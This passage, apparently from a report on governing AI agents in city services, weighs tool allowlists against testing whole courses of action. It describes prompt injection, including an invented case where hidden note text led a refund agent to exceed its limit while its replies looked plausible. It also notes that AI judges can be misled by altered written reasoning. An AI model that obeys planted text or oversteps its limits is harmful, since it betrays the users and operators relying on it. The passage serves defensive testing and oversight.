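### Limiting connections or testing whole courses of action

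One response is to restrict the agent to an approved list of tools and data sources, with a separate program that blocks everything else. Adding a tool then counts as a change, and the city can again use its links between changes and tests. The restriction holds even when the agent makes a poor decision, because the separate program enforces it.

But an agent can do harm with approved tools. If it has ten tools and takes five steps, it can use them in 100,000 possible sequences, before counting the different instructions it could give each tool. Suppose the ambulance agent may read cameras and change traffic lights. Both permissions are reasonable, but it might turn a light green before checking whether anyone is crossing. An approved source may also contain text that the agent mistakes for an instruction. A tool can also start to behave differently under the same name, which Mirto and colleagues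 identify as one way that evidence expires.

Testers can instead test whole courses of action. They give the agent realistic tasks, record every query, tool call and message, and judge the sequence as well as the final answer. In Srivastava's invented example of an agent that handles refunds, text hidden in a note led the agent to request a refund above its limit in 3 of 20 tests. Its reply to the customer could still look plausible, so a tester who read only the replies might miss the problem.

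These tests don't cover sequences that the testers didn't try or tools that the agent gains later. Even after 60 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be almost 5%. Another AI can judge more runs, but it makes errors of its own. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing only an agent's written reasoning, not its actions, raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

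It makes sense to restrict the agent's connections first. Otherwise, testers can't say what their sample of tasks represents, and the agent may leave the tested conditions on its first day. Testers can then test courses of action within the restriction, concentrating on irreversible actions. The loss of flexibility is a real disadvantage, especially in an emergency, but the city can add a useful tool after testing it.

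The restriction also needs testing. In the invented refund example, a separate check stopped all 25 attempts to exceed the limit, but 25 attempts were too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 13.7%, and the test plan permitted only 10%. For tools that change without notice, the city can send each one the same few queries every day and compare the answers. This would catch a new data format quickly, but not a change that affects only queries outside the daily set.
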